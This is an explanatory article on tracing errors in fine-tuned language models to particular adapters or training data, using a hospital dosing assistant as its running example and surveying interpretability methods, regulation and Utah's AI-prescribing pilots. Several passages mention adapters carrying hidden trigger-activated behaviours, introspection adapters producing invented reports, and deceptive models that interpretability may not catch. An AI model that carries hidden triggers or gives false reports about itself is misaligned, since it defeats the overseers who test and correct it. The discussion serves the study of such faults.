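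$$\text{weights of part } c \text{ at token } t = \begin{cases} \text{fine-tuned} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \\ \text{base} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The older approach replaces an activation with one from another run. This also overwrites everything the model had computed up to that point, so it is hard to tell whether a component retrieved the fact or only passed it on. Swapping the weights instead leaves the earlier results in place.

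Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on invented film casts and asked them to complete sentences with a co-star's name. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely. The fine-tuned weights mattered mainly in two places. At the first actor's name, they added information about the actor's new films ("enrichment"), and at the last token before the answer, they retrieved the co-star ("recall"). Using the fine-tuned weights only in these two places nearly restored full accuracy, while using them everywhere except these places gave almost none.

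In some cases, either place alone was enough. The hospital should therefore test them separately and together, as it would two adapters that each cause the error on their own.

The evidence comes from small models and simple facts. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, grafting the two places together still nearly restored the accuracy, but grafting either one alone was less effective. The investigator also has to know the question and the wrong answer beforehand. Grafting can show where the paracetamol error arises, but not that the adapter has also changed the dose the model gives for ibuprofen.

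### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, want to explain the whole computation by splitting a model's weights into understandable parts. As in LoRA, each part is a column times a row:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Such a split isn't unique, just as a LoRA adapter can be split into pieces in more than one way, so the researchers train the parts to meet two requirements. Only a few parts should be necessary for any given text, and removing any combination of the others should hardly change the output. During training, a second program searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

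They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and ended up with about 10,000 active parts. Removing some of these parts tests their causal role. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts reduced this to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. But these two parts are far from a full explanation. The researchers needed 162 parts to explain a similar prediction in a way that withstood the search for damaging removals.

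Bushnaq and colleagues further tested their understanding by changing one part by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA adapters trained to do the same. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The adapters' training examples came from places where the chosen part was active, so the decomposition had helped the adapters too. They call the task cherry-picked because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that they understood the part well enough to use it, but ordinary training worked better with enough examples.

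Removing the parts that the method labels unnecessary can still change the model's output, so an investigator who ignored them could miss a cause. In a search for the worst combination, the output had changed by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The study also decomposed one complete model, not the difference between two. To use the method on the downloaded adapter, someone would have to match the model's parts before and after the adapter was applied. The assistant may also be over a hundred times larger than the model in the study.

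### A true description can still blame the wrong adapter

These methods establish different things about a change:

| Method | Did something change? | What changed? | Where does it act? | Did it cause this answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Yes, after narrow training | The subject, few details | Not tested | No |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters | Unreliable, because of invented reports | Often the behaviour, not its trigger | No | No |
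| SAR (needs the data) | Unreliable, for the same reason | Often the behaviour, not its trigger | No | No |
| WeightWatch | Yes | Sometimes | Directions in each layer | Only if removing a direction changes the answer |
| Paul's classifier | Yes, for familiar training methods | The kind of training | No | No |
| Weight grafting | For the question tested | The investigator must already know | Tokens and parts of layers | Yes, by rerunning the question |
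| Decomposition into parts | Not tested on a change | Not tested on a change | Individual parts, in a small model | Yes, by removing parts |

The methods that best describe a weight change don't test whether it caused a particular answer. Suppose an introspection adapter correctly reports that the downloaded adapter makes the assistant play down the risks of medicines. Suppose also that the assistant gives the wrong dose, 8,000 milligrams, in 90 of 100 runs with the downloaded adapter and in 88 of 100 without it. The downloaded adapter then accounts for at most a small part of the error, and the main cause is probably a ward note or the base model. The hospital may still have good reason to remove the adapter, but removing it won't correct the dose.

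An adapter can also cause errors that even an accurate summary of its training would not mention. Pletenev and colleagues found that teaching a model ten new facts damaged its answers to unrelated questions, but a perfect description of that training would list only the ten facts. Reports from introspection adapters are much less complete than that, so the hospital can't clear an adapter just because its description doesn't mention doses.

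Hidden triggers weaken the inference further. Even if the adapter does contain a dangerous behaviour, that behaviour may appear only after a certain phrase. If the nurse didn't use the phrase, the behaviour probably played no part in the answer. The methods that describe behaviours can't reliably identify the phrase, so the investigator can't tell from the description whether the behaviour was active.

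The description also comes from a slightly different system, because the investigator has to load a second adapter to get it. Any test of the cause should leave that second adapter out.

A description is more useful for deciding what to test next. If the description is that the adapter makes the model play down risks, the hospital can ask about overdoses, side effects and dangerous drug combinations, each time with and without the adapter. This would help the safety officer work out how many other answers to check. Some of those tests will find nothing, because some descriptions are invented, but asking a few hundred extra questions is a small burden compared with missing a second wrong dose.

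## Should untraceable errors keep these models out of safety-critical use?

Untraceable errors shouldn't generally keep these models out of safety-critical use. A hospital can often correct a fault without knowing its cause, and regulators already allow some medical use of AI without requiring anyone to trace errors to particular weights. But untraceable errors are a good reason not to use a model for tasks where a wrong answer would do serious harm before anyone could catch it, especially if the operator keeps changing the model.

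### The argument for waiting

Safety-critical use is use in which an error can injure or kill someone. The argument for keeping these models out of it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In safety-critical use, people must be able to find and correct faults.
2. To find and correct a fault, they have to know its cause.
3. Nobody can reliably know the cause when the faulty knowledge is in a model's weights.
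4. So these models should stay out of safety-critical use until interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has improved.

Two well-known writers each make part of this argument. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to black boxes, models that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that their owners keep secret. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such models are hard to troubleshoot, and that adding a second model to explain the first leaves two to troubleshoot. But Rudin recommends using models that people can already understand, rather than waiting. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises the proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

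Rudin's evidence comes mostly from predictions made from tables of data. COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data.

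This evidence doesn't apply to an assistant that answers free-text questions, since no short list of rules can do that. But a table of maximum doses can supply some of the answers. It is fully interpretable, and for the nurse's question about paracetamol it is at least as accurate as any language model. Under Rudin's rule, the hospital should take the number from the table and use the model only to understand the question. This is a reason to move some facts out of the weights now, whatever happens in interpretability research.

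Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025 that many safety-critical settings didn't use AI because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior" and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He was describing what businesses did at the time, which has since partly changed. He also opposed making interpretability tests compulsory at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, although Amodei himself bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

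Amodei's concern is how to limit how badly a model can behave, which is also a separate problem from attribution. Such a limit would be valuable even if nobody could say which training example caused a given mistake, and perfect attribution after one accident would not limit how badly the model could behave in the next.

### Correcting a fault without knowing its cause

The second premise is the weakest. Suppose the assistant gave 4,000 milligrams on Monday and 8,000 on Tuesday, after an update. Restoring Monday's version corrects the dose without anyone having to know which discharge letter caused the error. A separate program that blocks any daily dose above 4,000 milligrams would also stop the error, whether it came from a ward note, an adapter or the base model.

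Neither remedy shows how many other answers were wrong. If the bad letter is still in the training set, the fault may also return with the next update. The premise is more convincing if weakened to the claim that people need to know the cause to be confident that a fault has gone completely and won't come back. Testing the model on many related questions can provide only some of that confidence.

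The third premise depends on what counts as a cause. The hospital can usually identify a faulty adapter by switching adapters on and off, even though the adapter's knowledge is stored in weights. It often can't identify the faulty training example. In some cases no single example is responsible, as when any 5% of a set of bad career advice was enough to make a model misbehave. Better interpretability couldn't trace such an error to one example, but it might still reveal that training had damaged the model's judgement before the damage harmed a patient.

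*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues against the view, which its author once held, that interpretability research is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The essay is about detecting models that deceive people, which is harder than tracing an error such as a wrong dose. But if its doubts are justified, a rule that bars these models from safety-critical use until interpretability can trace their errors could bar them indefinitely.

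Waiting also does harm that the argument leaves out. In an invented example, a hospital's staff make 12 serious dosing errors in every 10,000 orders. With an AI assistant, the total falls to 7, including 3 untraceable errors made by the assistant. Removing the assistant would prevent those 3 errors but bring back 8 others. A patient has no reason to prefer the higher error rate just because those errors are easier to explain. The comparison depends on accurate measurements, though, and an update to the assistant could immediately make them out of date.

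### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Critics point out that medicine has never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, a hospital should ask whether the assistant improves patients' outcomes in a proper trial, and a rule that favours explainable but less accurate systems will lead to more deaths.

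Some critics add that explanations of single decisions can make matters worse. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes research by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi suggesting that people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate. In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi and two colleagues argued that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and that thorough testing is a better safeguard. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who use "ersatz understanding" to mean the false impression that people get from after-the-fact explanations.

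Rudin agrees with these critics about such explanations. One example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered to a model. For a photograph of a dog, the map meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin concludes that people should replace the black box, while Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that people should test it.

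The criticism applies to some attribution methods more than others. When the hospital switches off an adapter and asks the question again, it tests the system itself. A ranking of training examples is closer to an after-the-fact story. If a letter containing "8,000" ranks first, an investigator may find that so convincing that nobody retrains the adapter to check. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) makes the general point that an explanation can be persuasive yet provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

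The comparison with drugs has a serious weakness, however. An aspirin tablet today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trials, whereas the hospital may give its assistant a new adapter every month. A trial covers one version. If a trial of n independent cases finds no errors, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

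$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the hospital therefore needs to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. With monthly updates, that would be about 36,000 answers a year. A small update or unchanged general scores wouldn't justify skipping the trial, since sequential edits can damage a model's judgement without changing its exam score.

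Doctors also do more attribution than the comparison suggests. When a patient on five drugs develops a rash, the doctor stops the drug most likely to have caused it and watches whether the rash clears. Occasionally the doctor restarts the drug to see whether the rash returns. This is ablation, and it works without knowledge of the mechanism, as long as the doctor can stop one drug and leave the others alone.

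By the same standard, a hospital wouldn't need to understand its adapters, but it would need to be able to remove each one separately. A model with separate adapters and good records meets that standard for its adapters. The medical comparison doesn't support using a model with a thousand unrecorded edits and several merged adapters, because that model doesn't meet the standard.

### What the law asks for

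The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An assistant that recommends drug doses would probably be one, because EU law generally treats software that guides treatment as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The original Act included medical devices in the second group.

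Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life, and Article 19 requires its provider to keep the logs for at least six months. The technical documentation must describe the training data, its origin, and the provider's changes to the system. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard its answers and stop it. All of this would help the hospital's investigation, but these articles don't require logs to show which adapter or training example produced an answer.

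The Act's rules on what providers must do after something goes wrong come closest to requiring attribution. A provider that learns that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During that investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A hospital or supplier should therefore save an exact copy of a faulty version before rolling it back.

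The Act doesn't specify how deep the investigation has to go. "The June adapter introduced the error, and no test covered it" would probably count as a cause, although a court could decide otherwise. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for the listed uses. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is much less than an account of the weights.

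US rules deal more directly with models that change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application each time. The FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for the data, retraining, testing and release of each one, and an assessment of their impact.

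The impact assessment should compare the device with and without each change, and consider how the changes affect one another and what they do together. An investigator would run a similar test on two adapters, but the maker has to think about it before release. The guidance covers the effects of a change and doesn't require the maker to explain how the change works inside the model. It also depends on the maker being able to describe the changes in advance, which is possible for a retraining schedule but may not be for an urgent edit to one drug's dose.

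Since February 2026, the FDA's general quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to determine the causes of nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement. As with the AI Act, tracing a failure to a version or a missing test would probably be enough to comply.

Aviation has a stricter standard for its software, DO-178C, which requires developers to link each requirement to the design, the code and the tests, and to link each piece of code back to a requirement. For software whose failure could cause a crash, the tests must also exercise the code's logic in great detail. No one can link each of the 65,536 numbers in a small LoRA adapter to a requirement in this way, and the requirement "state the correct dose" doesn't correspond to any particular group of them.

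DO-178C therefore comes closest to supporting the argument for waiting, although it requires a traceable design and does not require tracing a wrong output to a training example. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed a different approach for machine learning, called learning assurance, which relies on controlling the training data and process and testing the result. The agency's 2024 concept paper covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, so it would not cover an aircraft system that learned from each flight.

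These texts call for records, testing, control over changes and some investigation of failures, but none requires anyone to attribute an error to a cause inside a model's weights. A lawmaker who wanted to keep models with untraceable errors out of hospitals would have to write a new rule.

### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah has gone further than most governments in allowing medical use without such attribution. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from some licensing rules for a limited test. In January 2026 it exempted Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions a doctor already wrote. In October it added three pilots, which cover initial prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

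Doctors review the AI's decisions closely at first and less closely later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic proposes that a doctor check the prescriptions of the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes a stricter rule, under which a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. In Nolla Health's acne pilot, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

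These numbers are small. If doctors find no errors among 250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the formula for trials, and with 100 patients it could be 3%. The random checks can find further errors, but slowly. Suppose a fault affects one renewal in 1,000. With a 10% sample, an average of nine faulty renewals would go out unchecked before the sample caught one.

The counts also apply only to the version that the doctors reviewed. Both agreements require written approval for amendments to the company's proposal, but the proposal mainly describes procedures and safeguards, so a new adapter could change the system's answers without requiring an amendment. To keep the early reviews meaningful, a regulator could require the company to restart the count after each model update.

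The Doctronic proposal promises "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process", because the system logs every decision point. Such a log might show that the system checked for drug interactions and found none, but not why the model overlooked one or whether its training data caused the error.

The pilots limit harm mainly by keeping the task narrow. Doctronic's AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Pharmacists know that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The state can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason,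 so it doesn't have to find the cause of a problem before it acts.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, objecting to the Doctronic pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board wanted the state to suspend the pilot, and reviews that used doctors' decisions for comparison had rated the reported incidents between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), defending the state's agreements as controlled tests. The department also says that an agreement isn't an endorsement of the technology, and that one purpose of the agreements is to gather evidence before making permanent policy.

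The evidence from before the pilot doesn't settle the dispute. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI agreed with doctors on the main diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. Renewing a prescription is a different task, and agreement with doctors doesn't show how patients fared. The incident ratings are more relevant and so far reassuring, but a few months of renewals can't rule out a rare, serious error.

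### Five substitutes for attribution

A hospital that can't trace every error can organise its system so that it needs to do so less often. Five common engineering practices help, and each leaves some failures uncovered:

| Practice | What it makes possible | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned adapters | Identifying and switching off the adapter that was in use | Faults in the base model, faults of combination, the responsible training example |
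| One change at a time | Starting the search with the latest change | Old faults that a new change exposes, damage that builds up slowly |
| Regression tests | Catching known errors that come back | Questions nobody thought to include, hidden triggers |
| Rollback | Restoring good answers without a diagnosis | Faults older than the saved versions, actions already taken |
| Critical facts in external memory | Reading, correcting and deleting a fact | Entries that the search misses or the model ignores |

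Versioned adapters come first because the other practices depend on them. The hospital gives each adapter a number, never changes the adapter after release, and records which adapters were loaded for each answer. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of the field, defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific model version. The record must also include the base model, the number format and the merging method, since each can change what an adapter does.

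Making one change at a time lets the investigator know which change to check first, but that change may not be the whole cause, because it can expose an older fault. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the hospital accepts any update that lowers the model's safety test score by less than one percentage point, and each of twelve monthly updates lowers it by half a point. Every update passes, but after a year the score is six points lower. The hospital should therefore also compare each new version with the original.

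A regression test runs a new version on a fixed list of questions that earlier versions got right. The list has to be long to catch rare faults. If a fault affects one question in 1,000, a random list of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of missing it, and a list of 3,000 has a 5% chance. These figures assume that the list resembles what nurses really ask. A list of any length can miss a fault that occurs only with a particular phrase. The hospital can improve its chances of catching faults by adding every past error in several wordings, and by asking each question more than once, since the answers vary.

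Rollback is the quickest remedy, but it works only if the saved version was free of the fault. It also removes every improvement made since that version was saved. It doesn't delete any notes the assistant wrote to its memory during the faulty period or cancel any orders it sent to the pharmacy, so the hospital must also roll back the memory and have someone check the orders. If another company hosts the base model, the old version may no longer be available.

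Keeping critical facts in an external memory follows Rudin's advice most closely. A pharmacist can read the entry for paracetamol, correct it, and see who wrote it. But the model may still fail to find the entry or use it properly. The hospital is better protected if an ordinary program, separate from the model, compares every dose in an answer with the table and blocks any that exceed the limit.

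This check can still miss dangerous advice. A dose of 4,000 milligrams is within the usual adult limit but could be dangerous for a small child or someone with liver disease. The program also has to recognise the drug and the dose in the assistant's sentence. And it cannot catch advice that contains no number, such as an assurance that a patient's symptoms can wait until morning.

### When the hospital should refuse

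All five practices can miss a rare fault that has been in the model from the start and appears only on untested questions. The hospital's decision then depends on what happens after a wrong answer. When a nurse asks about paracetamol, the separate program checks the number, the nurse may notice that 8,000 looks high, and the pharmacy may question the order. These checks don't require anyone to trace the error, so the hospital could reasonably use the assistant for this task after testing it.

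Now suppose the same assistant were allowed to adjust patients' morphine pumps overnight without supervision. A wrong setting would reach the patient within seconds, and staff might not notice it in time. To show that fewer than one adjustment in a million was dangerous, the hospital would need to check about three million adjustments, find none dangerous, and repeat this after each new adapter. No hospital could do that every month. For this task the argument for waiting succeeds, unless the hospital freezes the model and puts hard limits on the pump, or researchers find a way to bound a model's errors by looking inside it.
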